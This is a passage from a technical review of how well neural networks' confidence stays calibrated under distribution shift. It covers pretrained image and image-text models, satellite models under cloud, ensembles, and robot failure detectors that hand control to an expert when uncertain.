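One family in the 2021 study, EfficientNet-NoisyStudent, was underconfident on clean images, and its calibration could improve as the images became more corrupted. Minderer and colleagues attributed this to label smoothing, which sets the training target for the correct class slightly below 100%. They did not count the improvement as better calibration, because the model's low confidence just happened to suit heavily corrupted images.

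Four years later, this exception had become common. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three newer models (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) with three older ones. On clean ImageNet images, ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time with a calibration error of 9.4%, and an older vision transformer was right 81.8% of the time with an error of 3.8%. The newer models were underconfident. On the new photographs collected by ImageNet's procedure, their calibration error fell by 2.2 to 3.7 percentage points, while the older models' error rose by 1.6 to 5.1 points.

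Suppose a model has 86% accuracy and 77% average confidence on familiar images, and both fall to 60% under shift. The gap closes because accuracy falls by 26 points and confidence by only 17. If an engineer had first raised the model's confidence to match its accuracy on familiar images, the model would have been overconfident after the shift. Hekler and colleagues observed this with EVA. Under the strongest corruption, its calibration error was 3.4 points higher with temperature scaling than without correction.

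As the shift got stronger, confidence rose less relative to accuracy in the newer models than in the older ones. After correction, the newer models still had lower calibration errors under severe shift.

The calibration advantage seen on ImageNet only partly carried over to photographs of skin lesions. When Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned ConvNeXt and BEiT on these photographs and then corrupted the test images, calibration error rose with classification error, as it had for older networks. ConvNeXt still had the lowest calibration error of the four models tested. The researchers conclude that the ImageNet results came from extensive pretraining on similar images rather than from the architecture. They did not vary pretraining and architecture separately, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

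### Fine-tuned models and image-text models

On other subjects too, classifiers fine-tuned from large pretrained models were better calibrated under shift than those trained from scratch. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, found this by training 420 models on eight tasks with real shifts, including new hospital scanners, new wildlife cameras and different tissue stains. The advantage held whichever correction the researchers applied, and a separate test showed that the pretrained models' larger size did not account for it.

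Ensembles of three models still improved calibration, and ensembles of fine-tuned models performed best overall. Applying temperature scaling to each member before averaging worked better under shift than applying it to the average, but often worse on familiar images. This may be because averaging the scaled members lowers confidence, slightly too far for familiar images but enough to offset some of the overconfidence under shift.

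Roschewitz and colleagues found an easy way to improve the calibration of single models under shift. Before fitting the correction, they added photographs of textures to the calibration set, about one for every ten calibration images. This helped even on medical scans, which look nothing like the textures. However, it often increased calibration error on images like the training data, and it did not help ensembles.

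Image-text models such as CLIP can classify images without fine-tuning. CLIP compares an image with a written description of each class and picks the closest match. *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports an average calibration error of 4.4% for CLIP across ten image datasets, ranging from 1.6% for everyday objects to 9.1% for satellite images.

Adapting CLIP can undo this. Prompt tuning keeps the model fixed and uses labelled examples of some classes to learn a replacement for the wording of the descriptions. *M-PFT* (2026) reports that on classes left out of the tuning, the average calibration error rose from 4.4% to 12.6% with one common method and to 9.0% with another. Engineers therefore cannot assume that a pretrained model's calibration survives adaptation. These results are consistent with the benefit found by Roschewitz and colleagues, who compared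 fine-tuned models with models trained from scratch, not with the untuned original.

Some of this loss of calibration can be avoided. *How (Mis)calibrated is your Federated CLIP and what to do about it?* (2025) studied training spread over several separate datasets and found that fine-tuning the image and text encoders balanced accuracy and calibration better than prompt tuning did. *D-TPT* (2025) adjusts the prompt for each new image with an added term that limits miscalibration. On four shifted versions of ImageNet, its calibration error was 1.1 points lower than untuned CLIP's. *Shift-Aware Calibration for Fine-Tuned CLIP* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2025) runs each image through both the original and the fine-tuned model and uses the difference between their outputs to correct the confidence. The correction needs no further training and improved calibration across 11 datasets, both on classes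 used in fine-tuning and on unseen ones.

Models that answer in text can also state their confidence as a number. In *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, Ortiz (2026) asked the older Google model Gemini 2.0 Flash 300 questions about videos. With up to 18 frames from each video, the model's calibration error was only 1.8%. With 6 frames, its median confidence was still 0.9, which Ortiz takes as evidence that confidence does not reflect the available information.

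The effect on a confidence threshold for refusing questions was milder than this suggests. At one fixed threshold, the system answered 63.7% of the questions with all the frames and 53.7% with 6 frames, and about 9% of its answers were wrong in both cases. The error rate stayed steady because the system refused more questions. A third of the questions were about things visible in a single frame, so unchanged confidence on those could well be justified.

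### Satellite images under cloud

The clearest evidence against a general cure comes from models for satellite and aerial images. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, took eight models pretrained on such images and seven pretrained on everyday photographs. They kept each model fixed and trained only a linear classifier (a probe) on its features, for four classification tasks. They then added artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images at five strengths. These are the average calibration errors:

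| Pretrained on | Clean | Cloud, strength 3 | Cloud, strength 5 | Noise, strength 5 | Blur, strength 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite and aerial images | 3.4% | 40% | 56% | 74% | 33% |
| Everyday photographs | 3.8% | 24% | 39% | 55% | 19% |

The two groups also had almost equal accuracy on clean images. Across all the models, accuracy fell from 84% on clean images to 34% at cloud strength 3 and 15% at strength 5. If nearly all of the calibration error was overconfidence, average confidence was still about 69% at strength 3 and 65% at strength 5. Pretraining still helped calibration, since a baseline with random, untrained filters had a calibration error of 65% at strength 3.

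The models' ranking by calibration error also changed. The rank correlation between clean images and cloud strength 3 was 0.07, so choosing the model that was best calibrated on clean images would have been little better than choosing at random. Minderer and colleagues' more hopeful finding about rankings may therefore be specific to ImageNet and models fine-tuned on it.

Lehmann and colleagues tried three remedies. After temperature scaling fitted on clean images, the satellite models' calibration error at cloud strength 3 was 40.3%, up from 40.0%. Ensembles of five probes lowered the error by about 4 points on average for the satellite models and by less than 1 point for the others. For one model, the ensemble improved calibration at strength 3 but worsened it at strength 5.

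The third remedy replaced the linear probe with a Gaussian process. This roughly halved the signed calibration error under heavy cloud at similar accuracy, but tripled the calibration error on clean images, from 3.6% to 10.8%. A robot with this output layer would be safer in heavy cloud, but its confidence would be less reliable in clear weather, where it might spend most of its time.

On clean images, using a confidence threshold to reject these models' least confident 10% of predictions raised accuracy on the rest, but this gain shrank towards zero as the corruption got stronger. The models had become confidently wrong on so many images that confidence could no longer separate correct predictions from incorrect ones.

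Lehmann and colleagues looked for a cause in the models' features. Corruption changed the overall arrangement of features less in the satellite models than in the others, although the satellite models lost at least as much accuracy. If features hardly change when cloud covers a scene, the probe receives nearly the same input, so its confidence should change little. The evidence is a correlation across 15 models, and Panopticon is a notable exception. Its features were also stable, but it had the smallest share of confident errors on strongly altered images.

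The results apply to fixed encoders with artificial corruptions. Full fine-tuning might change them, and the researchers did not test it.

### Why ensembles may lose force

Pretraining may reduce the disagreement between members that ensembles rely on. Members fine-tuned from the same checkpoint (a saved model) start with identical weights, except in any new output layer, and fine-tuning usually changes those weights only a little. If the checkpoint's features strongly favour a wrong class on an unfamiliar input, all the members will probably favour it too.

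The probes of Lehmann and colleagues are an extreme case, because all five receive the same features. A linear classifier trained with a penalty on large weights also has a single best solution, so probes with different random starts end up nearly identical if training runs to completion. Some of the small gain from these ensembles may have come from their training procedure, which differed from the single probe's.

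Size might reduce disagreement as well. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, starts from a common measure of disagreement among $M$ members with predictions $p_1,\dots,p_M$:

$$I = H\!\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}p_m\right)-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}H(p_m),$$

where $H$ is entropy. Suppose two networks give the first of two classes a probability of 0.9 and two others give it 0.1. The average is 0.5, and the disagreement is $0.69-0.33=0.37$ (after rounding). Now pair each network of the first kind with one of the second and treat each pair as a single model. Both pairs predict 0.5, so the disagreement between them is zero.

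As the groups of networks grow, each group's average approaches the same prediction and the disagreement between groups vanishes, which Kirsch calls epistemic uncertainty collapse. Kirsch suggests that one large network may behave like such a group because its layers average over many units, which would make an ensemble of large networks an ensemble of ensembles.

In the example, the overall prediction is 0.5 with or without the pairing, so a trigger based on the ensemble's averaged confidence would still fire, but one based on disagreement among its members would not.

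Kirsch tested the first part of the argument by splitting 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10 into equal groups, ranging from 24 groups of one to two groups of twelve. As the groups grew, disagreement between them on pictures of house numbers shrank and became slightly less useful for telling those pictures from familiar images. Group size may not explain the whole decline, because having fewer groups also makes disagreement harder to estimate. However, disagreement also shrank with larger groups in a small regression problem where the number of groups stayed at ten.

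The second part, about single large networks, has weaker support. Kirsch trained ensembles of ten networks on MNIST's handwritten digits and found that as the networks got wider, they disagreed less on both digits and pictures of clothing, while accuracy stayed about the same. The wider ensembles were still slightly better at telling clothing from digits. The disagreement scores shrank but kept their order, so a designer could compensate by lowering the threshold, but a threshold carried over from a smaller model would flag too few unfamiliar inputs.

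Kirsch then looked for smaller networks within a large one. An algorithm selected ten overlapping parts of a single wide MNIST network, choosing parts that each classified digits well but differed as much as possible. Their disagreement was close to that of ten separately trained wide networks. However, the entropy of their averaged prediction was worse at detecting clothing images than the entropy of the original network's prediction. With pretrained ImageNet models, comparing predictions for different regions of an image gave mixed results. Choosing parts for their differences makes some disagreement likely, so the disagreement is weak evidence that the large network averages over such parts in normal use. Kirsch acknowledges that the experiments do not prove this mechanism.

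None of these ensembles started from a shared checkpoint, so the experiments are evidence about size, not fine-tuning. The evidence on fine-tuning is indirect. Ensembling brought almost no benefit in the study by Seligmann and colleagues, whose language models all started from one checkpoint, but it did help in the study by Roschewitz and colleagues, who used several different pretrained models. The two studies also differ in their data, tasks and models. A direct test would fine-tune one ensemble from a single checkpoint and another from several, then compare them on the same shifted data. Until someone does this, using different pretrained models is the more cautious choice for an engineer who can run an ensemble.

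### What counts as unfamiliar

An image of a house number is clearly unlike the training data of a network trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. Whether an input is unlike a pretrained model's training data depends on whether that means the pretraining data or the fine-tuning data. Deer may be absent from the driving scenes used for fine-tuning but appear in thousands of the pretraining images. The model's features may then represent deer well, although its output layer has no class for them.

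Researchers use cartoons and sketches of ImageNet's classes as benchmarks for distribution shift because ImageNet consists mostly of photographs. A model pretrained on images from the web has probably learned from many cartoons and sketches. Its good calibration on these benchmarks may show that it copes with new kinds of image, or only that it was trained on similar ones.

Often nobody outside the company that trained a model can check whether an input differs from the training data. OpenAI has not released CLIP's training images, and Google has not released the collection of 300 million images that Minderer and colleagues used. Without the data, an engineer cannot search for similar images, measure an input's distance from the pretraining set or calculate the weights that correct for a covariate shift. For a pretrained robot policy, the engineer would have to search recorded movements as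 well as images and text.

Even a full list of the training images might not show which inputs differ from what a model was trained on. Many developers of satellite models leave cloudy images out of pretraining, which could help explain overconfidence under cloud, but Lehmann and colleagues found the same gap between satellite models and models for everyday photographs under blur and sensor noise. They point out that developers of models for everyday photographs often blur images and alter their colours during training, while developers of satellite models mostly crop, flip or mask them. A model can therefore have trained on blurred images even if the original collection contained none.

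An engineer can avoid part of the problem by defining shift relative to the held-out data used to set the threshold. Temperature scaling and conformal prediction require new inputs to resemble those data, regardless of what was in the pretraining data. But the held-out images must also be new to the model. If they came from a public dataset used in pretraining, the model may perform better on them than on new images of the same kind. The threshold would then be too lenient even before the robot's surroundings change.

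## 2017 to 2026: robots that hand over control when uncertain

In most of the studies described so far, researchers measured a network's confidence but nothing depended on it. A robot's uncertainty estimate can determine what it does next, and a bad estimate can make the robot crash or keep stopping for no reason.

### Early experiments

Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*, taught a quadrotor and a radio-controlled car to avoid obstacles. Their networks predicted the probability of a collision from a camera image and a planned sequence of movements. The researchers trained several networks on random resamples of the data (bootstrapping), added dropout, and used the spread of the predictions as the uncertainty. The planner's penalty for a possible collision rose with both speed and uncertainty, with no set threshold,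 so the robot slowed down where the predictions disagreed. Robots trained this way had fewer high-speed collisions during training than robots that ignored uncertainty. The result covers robots that are still learning their surroundings, so it doesn't show how a trained robot would behave somewhere new.

*EnsembleDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018) uses uncertainty to decide whether the policy or the expert controls the robot while the policy learns from the expert. The policy acts only if the members of an ensemble roughly agree and their average action is close to the expert's, both within limits the designer chooses. Otherwise the expert takes over. In simulations of a pendulum and a running robot, learning was safer than with earlier versions of the same training method. The policy met unfamiliar states when it drifted from the expert's usual path, but the pendulum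 and the robot themselves did not change. After training, when the expert is no longer present, only the agreement check can still work.

Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020) tested self-driving under distribution shift in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* Each network in their ensemble estimated how likely an expert would be to follow a given plan, and disagreement among the networks marked a scene as unfamiliar. The car could then choose a plan that scored well under every network, or ask an expert driver if the disagreement exceeded a threshold. In simulated scenes unlike those in the training data, such as roundabouts, the method detected and recovered from some shifts but not all.

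### What a trigger needs

For a fallback trigger to work, the uncertainty estimate has to be higher for bad cases than for good ones. The failure rate at a given threshold also has to stay similar after the inputs shift. A threshold that allows 5% failures in the laboratory should not allow 30% outside it. Finally, prediction errors have to be linked to task failures, because a robot can misjudge something harmless or fail even when each prediction looked fine.

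A good ranking does not guarantee a useful threshold, as the earlier example of 100 inputs shows. After the lighting changed, the network was right on 70% of the 70 inputs with confidence 0.95 and on 40% of the 30 with confidence 0.60, so the ranking was intact. These are the designer's options:

| Threshold | Actions executed | Failures among them |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 or lower | 100 | 39% |
| Above 0.60, up to 0.95 | 70 | 30% |
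| Above 0.95 | 0 | – |

The only confidence threshold that brings the failure rate below 30% is one that stops the robot altogether. The 21 wrong predictions in the confident group have the same confidence as the 49 right ones, so a rule based on confidence alone cannot separate them. Recalibration would reveal the problem by lowering the confidence of all 70 from 0.95 to 0.70, but the designer would still need a second source of information to tell the wrong predictions from the right ones.

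### A gate whose threshold moved

The threshold failed in a different way on the four-legged robot of Wang and colleagues, which closes its gate and ignores the camera when an image's score drops below 0.5. The researchers trained the gate on blocked images, random noise and large rectangular patches. They then tested it in simulation on damage it had not seen: stripes and elliptical patches that resemble reflections.

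| Damage to the images | Damaged image scores lower than a clean one | Damaged images caught at 0.5 | Clean images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinds used in training | 99.9% | 96.9% | 0.4% |
| New kinds | 99.5% | 76.0% | 0.3% |

The ranking hardly changed, but the share of damaged images that the gate missed rose from 3% to 24%. More of the scores for the new damage were above the threshold, though most were still below the scores for clean images. A higher threshold would probably have caught many more damaged images with few false alarms, but a designer could not have known this without examples of the new damage. The test may overstate how often the gate would miss damage in practice, because it applies the 0.5 threshold to each image separately, whereas on the robot a closed gate stays closed until the score reaches 0.8.

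Wang and colleagues also compared the full system with two simpler ones on rough ground, slopes and stairs, using stronger versions of the damage from training. The full system crossed the terrain in 95% to 100% of simulated trials. A system without the gate, but with a policy that had practised walking blind, succeeded in 73% to 96%. A policy that had never practised walking blind failed every time. Most of the benefit therefore came from a good fallback, and the gate added the rest.

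The researchers covered the physical robot's lens, shone a flashlight into it, waved a mirror in front of it, and altered the depth images with software. They ran 180 trials on flat ground and stairs, but in a third of them the robot was only told to stand still. It failed seven times, always on stairs. Five of the failures came with artificial motion blur, a kind of damage not used in training.

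The experiments also show why a raw uncertainty estimate can be a poor trigger. The network predicts a variance for its terrain estimate, and this variance rose sharply while the robot was in the air over a gap, because the edges had left the camera's view, even though the image was undamaged. A simple limit on the variance might have switched off the robot's vision mid-jump. The gate takes the variance as an input, but it was trained on labelled examples of damage to decide when to close, and it rejected only 0.4% of clean images during jumps and climbs.

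### Confidence in the next action

The confidence of a large robot policy usually concerns its next movement, while the person relying on it wants to know whether the task will succeed. Zollo and Zemel measured how well the two agree. They tested four vision-language-action models on four sets of simulated household tasks, plus compressed versions of one model, which made 22 settings with 500 trials each. The models choose actions from a fixed vocabulary, much as a language model chooses words. For a model that describes each movement with $D$ numbers, let $p_d$ be the probability of the value that it chose for number $d$. The confidence is the average of these probabilities:

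$$\text{confidence} = \frac{p_1+p_2+\dots+p_D}{D}.$$

Training doesn't tie this number to the outcome of the task, but it can still be informative because, in familiar situations, a policy tends both to succeed and to assign high probability to the movements it chooses. For two of the models, the calibration error before the first movement was lower on tasks where they succeeded more often. The other two, which encode their movements less directly, showed no clear pattern.

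Zollo and Zemel then tracked confidence during the task in six of the settings. Calibration improved sharply until about the halfway point, then levelled off or worsened. The gap in confidence between successful and failed trials was also widest around the middle. A second model showed the same pattern. Early in a trial, the robot has observed little of the relevant information. Late in a failed trial, the policy can have high confidence in its next movement, such as closing the gripper, even though the robot has already knocked over the bottle it needed to grasp.

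Even without a shift, when confidence was averaged over all the steps so far, the Brier score improved as the trial went on, but the calibration error mostly got worse. The Brier score improved because failed trials got relatively low averages. Near the end, almost all the trials with the lowest averages had failed, but their averages were still high in absolute terms. A threshold of 0.80 might have let these trials continue, although a limit chosen for that stage of the task could have stopped them.

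The researchers sketched such a limit for a robot placing a wine bottle on a rack. The robot would stop if its confidence fell into the lowest 10% for that stage of the task and its hand was close to an object. In one trial, this would have stopped the robot before it touched the bottle it later knocked over. In another trial, which succeeded, confidence fell below the limit during a grasp. The rule also depended on the percentage of the task completed, which is known only afterwards, so a working version would have to estimate the robot's progress.

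Rewording the instruction made it possible to use a single policy as a kind of ensemble. The policy acted on the original wording, such as "pick up the black bowl", but the researchers averaged its confidence over 20 paraphrases, such as "lift the black bowl". This cut one model's calibration error by up to about 40%. All of these tests used policies adapted to the tasks, without a physical robot or any deliberate shift away from the training data, so they show how calibration varies under good conditions.

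### Confidence from familiarity

Many newer robot policies use flow matching, which turns random numbers step by step into a smooth movement, rather than assigning probabilities to a fixed list of movements. For such policies, *VLAConf* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses the policy's internal features to judge how familiar the situation is, and estimates the chance of success from that.

They measure familiarity by training a small network on coin flips. Each moment of each successful demonstration gets its own random list of $d$ values, each $+1$ or $-1$, and the network learns to predict the list from the features. If a situation occurred only once, the network can memorise its list. If it occurred $n$ times with different lists, the best prediction is their average $\bar c$, in which the values mostly cancel out:

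$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{d}\lVert\bar c\rVert^2\right] = \frac{1}{n}.$$

The size of the output therefore falls from 1 for a situation seen once to 0.01 for one seen 100 times. Similar situations share the network's weights, so in practice the method counts near matches too. The network also receives the number of steps taken so far, since an open gripper is normal before a grasp but a bad sign after the robot should have lifted something. A final correction then converts the score into a probability of success, using two parameters fitted on labelled successes and failures.

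Huang and colleagues compared their method with simpler ones on a flow-matching policy that succeeded in about 91% of simulated trials:

| Method | Expected calibration error | Brier score | Failed trial gets lower confidence than a successful one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always state the average success rate | 1.7% | 0.094 | 50.0% |
| Linear classifier on the same features | 5.6% | 0.072 | 73.1% |
| VLAConf | 6.2% | 0.068 | 87.6% |

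The constant forecast had the lowest calibration error, but it is useless as a trigger for handing over control. VLAConf had the highest calibration error of the three but was by far the best at ranking.

The researchers also changed the objects, layout, lighting, camera position and other features of the simulated tasks. The success rate of another policy fell from 78% to 50% on one collection of altered tasks and to 34% on a second. After the researchers refitted the final correction on labelled trials from each altered collection, VLAConf's calibration error was only about 3% on both. This shows that the familiarity score stays informative after a shift, but not whether a correction fitted beforehand would still have given the right probabilities. Even after refitting, negative log-likelihood was high under some changes of lighting and wording despite high success rates, which suggests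 a few very confident failures.

On a physical robot arm, Huang and colleagues ran 151 trials of three tasks without a deliberate shift. They conclude that the confidence remained informative, but a comparison with a constant forecast casts doubt on this. A forecaster who always states a success rate of $p$, and is right about it, gets a Brier score of $p(1-p)$:

| Task | Successes | VLAConf's Brier score | Brier score of the constant forecast |
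|---|---|---|---|
| Put a cup on a table | 48 of 50 | 0.053 | 0.038 |
| Put a toy duck in a cooker | 43 of 53 | 0.155 | 0.153 |
| Fold a towel | 24 of 48 | 0.271 | 0.250 |

VLAConf did no better on any of the tasks than a constant forecast equal to the success rate. That comparison is a little unfair, since nobody knows the success rate exactly in advance. But predicting 50% for every towel would also have beaten VLAConf on the hardest task.

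In simulation, the researchers had an expert policy take over for a few movements when confidence was low. Helping in 10% of 300 trials raised success from 88.7% to 94.7%, compared with 89.7% when they helped in a random 9%. With help in 30% of the trials, VLAConf reached only 92.0%, while a rule that called the expert at a fixed time reached 94.0% with slightly less help. The researchers picked the trials to help by looking at complete recordings, but a robot at work would need a threshold fixed in advance.

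### Two signals at once

In the 100-input example, only a second source of information could have separated the confident errors from the correct predictions. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) combines two signals in a failure detector called FIPER.

One of FIPER's two signals measures how unfamiliar the robot's observations are. A fixed network with random weights turns each observation into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to produce the same list, using only observations from successful trials. The gap between their outputs tends to be small for familiar observations and large for new ones. The other signal measures the policy's uncertainty. At each step, the policy generates many possible movements, and FIPER calculates their entropy. Variance would be misleading because a policy that can pass an obstacle on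 the left or the right generates very different movements even when it has high confidence in both. FIPER adds up each signal over a short period and raises an alarm only if both exceed their limits.

The researchers set the limits using only successful trials, 50 in simulation and 10 on physical robots. They then caused failures by changing the size of blocks, the position of targets, the twist of a rope or the starting position of a chair. FIPER's balanced accuracy, the average of the percentage of failures it caught and the percentage of successes it didn't flag, was 78% over five tasks, compared with 69% for the best earlier method. FIPER did best on the two physical tasks, with 85% for folding a rope and 96% for pushing a chair, and worst on sorting blocks in simulation, with 66%.

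These averages used limits that change over the course of a trial and have no guarantee. With another kind of limit, conformal prediction guarantees that the false alarm rate stays below a chosen level, provided that the new trials resemble the calibration trials. The target rates were between 1% and 10%, but this version still interrupted 16% of successful trials, probably because many of those trials took place under changed conditions, which the guarantee does not cover. The guarantee also does not limit missed failures, and this version missed 28% of failures.

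Which version is better depends on how often the robot fails. The table uses the losses from the start of the report, which are 4 for a failure that isn't prevented and 1 for an unnecessary handover. It assumes that every correct alarm comes in time.

| Rule | Failures caught | Successes interrupted | Loss if 10 of 100 trials would fail | Loss if 50 of 100 would fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both signals, guaranteed limits | 72% | 16% | 26 | 64 |
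| Both signals, changing limits | 91% | 35% | 35 | 36 |
| Either signal, limits as in the first row | 98% | 82% | 75 | 45 |
| Never hand over | 0% | 0% | 40 | 200 |
| Always hand over | 100% | 100% | 90 | 50 |

When the robot rarely fails, the guaranteed limits work best. When it fails often, they work worse than handing over control every time, and the more sensitive limits work best. A shift that makes the robot fail more often can therefore turn a well-chosen threshold into a bad one, even if the detector still catches the same share of failures.

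### Disagreement between two copies

A later method from some of the same researchers goes back to ensembles. Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, fine-tune two copies of one pretrained policy on the same data in different orders. A flow-matching policy follows a velocity field $u_s$, which gives the direction in which to push the random numbers at each stage $s$ between 0 and 1. The researchers prove that, under some technical conditions, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the movements that two such policies produce is

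$$D_{\text{KL}} = \int_0^1 \frac{s}{1-s}\;\mathbb{E}\,\lVert u_s^{1}(x_s)-u_s^{2}(x_s)\rVert^2\,ds,$$

where $x_s$ is a partly formed movement from the first policy. The robot can estimate this by comparing the two copies' velocities while it computes its next movement. The weight $s/(1-s)$ makes disagreement count for more as the movement nears completion.

The researchers call their estimate well calibrated, but they mean that tasks with higher uncertainty have lower success rates. The rank correlation between low uncertainty and success was 0.71, 0.53 and 0.44 for three policies. These results are evidence only about how well the estimate ranks whole tasks. The estimate has no probability scale, so a designer still has to find the threshold from data.

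With limits set on 10 to 20 successful trials per task, the method detected failures with a balanced accuracy of 79% on simulated tasks with altered layouts, cameras and other conditions. It reached 73% on a physical arm with unfamiliar objects in the background, such as fruit or a pan. Its main advantage was that it interrupted the robot less often when a change was harmless, such as a piece of fruit that doesn't affect how to grasp a bowl. It let 81% of successful trials continue, compared with 58% and 54% for two methods that look only for unfamiliar observations.

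The copies' disagreement was useful even though they all started from one pretrained model, which could have weakened the ensemble. Four copies did better than two on the physical arm (78% against 73%), but took about 2.5 times as long as a single policy to compute a movement, compared with 1.5 times for two. The researchers did not compare these copies with policies that had been pretrained separately, so the shared starting point may still have reduced their disagreement.

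### Robots with damage

In *What Must a Model Tell a Planner?*, Iqbal and Kumar (2026) studied a shift in the robot itself. They weakened the motors of simulated four-legged and two-legged robots, added weight and made their feet slippery. Each altered robot first made two fairly safe test walks. It then had to choose between a short hazardous route, a mixed route and a long easy one, or decline the mission. A route counted as infeasible if the robot's chance of completing it was below 70%.

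The researchers compared a model that predicts which route an expert planner would choose with models that predict what would happen on each route. They adjusted every planner on 100 damaged robots so that it would select an infeasible route in at most 5% of missions on average. At this limit, the four-legged robots declined 32% of missions with the model of expert choices and 7% to 8% with the models that predicted outcomes. The planner based on expert choices could only decline when confidence in its top-ranked route was low, whereas a planner that estimates each route's chance of success can switch to the long, easy one. Training with heavier penalties for infeasible routes removed most of this difference, but the best penalty depended on the chosen limit.

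The 5% guarantee covers only new robots with damage like that of the calibration robots. For other robots, the researchers added a check that makes the planner decline a mission if the test walks look too unusual. The check uses the variance of a Gaussian process, a simpler model than a neural network. They tested it on 80 four-legged robots with worse damage, such as four or five weak joints instead of at most three. The planners declined 45% to 61% of missions and selected an infeasible route in 3.5% to 4.4% of them, below the 5% limit.

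That success looks weaker among the missions that the robots accepted. For one of the planners that predict outcomes, the share of accepted missions with an infeasible route rose from about 3.0% to 6.6%. The overall figure stayed low because the robots declined so many missions, each of which counted as free of risk. The researchers also calculated each route's result from separate recordings of each type of terrain, and no robot walked a whole route.

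The next table shows where each of the recent studies tested a shift.

| Study | Shift in simulation | Physical robot |
|---|---|---|
| Zollo and Zemel | None | None |
| Huang and colleagues | Objects, layout, lighting, camera and others, after refitting | 151 trials, no deliberate shift |
| Römer and colleagues (2025) | Sizes, shapes and positions of objects | Two tasks, with shift |
| Römer and colleagues (2026) | Layout, camera and others | Three tasks, with new background objects |
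| Wang and colleagues | Damaged depth images | 180 trials with a disturbed camera |
| Iqbal and Kumar | Worse damage to the robot | None |

Three of the six studies tested a trigger on physical robots under shift, but they measured how well it detected failures or how often the robot succeeded. None of the six measured whether a stated probability of success stayed correct on a physical robot after a shift.

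### The effect on the task

In their 2022 position paper, Sinha and colleagues argue that measuring uncertainty about a network's inputs is an important first step but not enough to monitor a robot. They say a monitor should also estimate how an error would affect the task. Their example is a delivery drone whose detector misses unfamiliar kinds of objects. Missing a rare bird far away will probably do no harm, while missing a nearby tree can cause a crash. A monitor that responds equally to both will either land the drone unnecessarily or fail to prevent crashes.

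In the example of 100 inputs, every wrong prediction counted as a failure. If 15 of the 21 confident errors had been harmless mistakes about distant birds, only 6 of the 70 executed actions would have ended badly, or about 9% instead of 30%. The same threshold would have been far less dangerous, even though the network was just as poorly calibrated. Conversely, a threshold that lets through only a few errors can still be dangerous if they all concern trees.

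Sinha and colleagues also point out that a robot's errors come in runs. Engineers usually train a network on images from many trips in random order, but a single trip tends to have one kind of weather. If a detector misses a tree in 30% of images and each miss is independent, the chance of ten misses in a row is about 6 in a million. If rain causes the misses and lasts the whole trip, the chance could be close to 30%. A calibration error averaged over separate images does not distinguish these cases. Sinha and colleagues offer no experiments. They describe detecting harmful shifts during a task, without assuming independent inputs, as a largely open problem.

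Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, three members of the same group, later turned part of this argument into a method in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023). They first decide how large an error in the robot's estimated position the controller can tolerate. The monitor then has to detect only larger errors, so an unfamiliar image that leads to a small error needs no alarm.

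To set the monitor's threshold, they collect trials in which the error did exceed the limit, and record the uncertainty score at the first moment when it happened. With $N$ such examples and a chosen miss rate $\delta$, conformal prediction gives

$$P(\text{missed alarm}) \;\le\; \delta + \frac{1}{N+1} + \text{TV},$$

where TV is the total variation distance between the faults in the calibration trials and those in use. With 99 examples and $\delta=0.05$, the bound is 6% if the two kinds of fault are alike. If their distance is 0.3, it is 36%, and the researchers note that nobody can put a tight limit on this distance without further assumptions. They therefore recommend trial runs in the new setting before the robot starts work there. Their simulated aircraft shows the need for this. It steered along a runway with a network trained on clear mornings, and when rain began after 20 seconds,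 it ran off the runway in all 20 runs.

Their controller also always keeps a safe fallback within reach. In one simulation, a drone loses its vision while landing. An ordinary controller crashes it, while theirs has kept open a path back into the air. In another, the drone has to cross a road where it must not land. It slows down before the road and crosses only after finding a path that would let it reach safe ground on the far side without its camera. The researchers gave the drone a perfect monitor in both simulations, so they tested planning, not detection.

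A perfect alarm would not have saved a drone that was already over the road and could not reach safe ground. Wang and colleagues' legged robot has a similar limit. They tested damaged vision only on terrain the robot can cross blind, because it cannot jump gaps or climb high platforms without seeing them. If its camera fails just before a jump, closing the gate helps only if the robot still has room to stop.

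## What the benchmark studies can and cannot show

An engineer who picks the method with the lowest calibration error in a benchmark assumes that the score measures calibration properly, that the method caused the improvement, and that the improvement will hold under shifts the benchmark did not test. There are reasons to doubt all three assumptions.

### Bias in the calibration error

Expected calibration error compares average confidence with accuracy within groups of predictions, so overconfidence and underconfidence in the same group can cancel. Suppose a network assigns 85% confidence to 100 inputs and is right on 95 of them, then assigns 95% confidence to another 100 and is right on 85. If all 200 predictions fall into one group, average confidence and accuracy are both 90%, and the calibration error is zero. If the two sets fall into separate groups, the error is 10%. A system that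 acts only on predictions above 90% confidence and hands over the rest would therefore act on the less accurate set, even though the single-group calibration error is zero.

Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, proved that, with unlimited data, grouping can hide calibration error but never add to it. For any choice of groups, there is a case in which the measured error is zero and the true error is at least 0.49, on a scale from 0 to 1. They also recalibrated an ImageNet classifier and measured its error with more and more groups. With 15 groups, the number that Guo and colleagues used, the error seemed to be about 2%, but finer groups showed that it was at least twice as high. (These figures are for a root-mean-square version of the error. The usual version behaved similarly.)

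Small samples inflate the measured calibration error, because chance differences between accuracy and confidence add up instead of cancelling out. A perfectly calibrated network that is right about 80% of the time in each of 15 equal groups would, by chance alone, have an average calibration error of about 1.2% on 10,000 images, 7% on 300 and 10% on 150. Huang and colleagues ran about 150 trials on a physical robot arm. A calibration error of 7% from 300 trials is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what a perfectly calibrated network would have scored.

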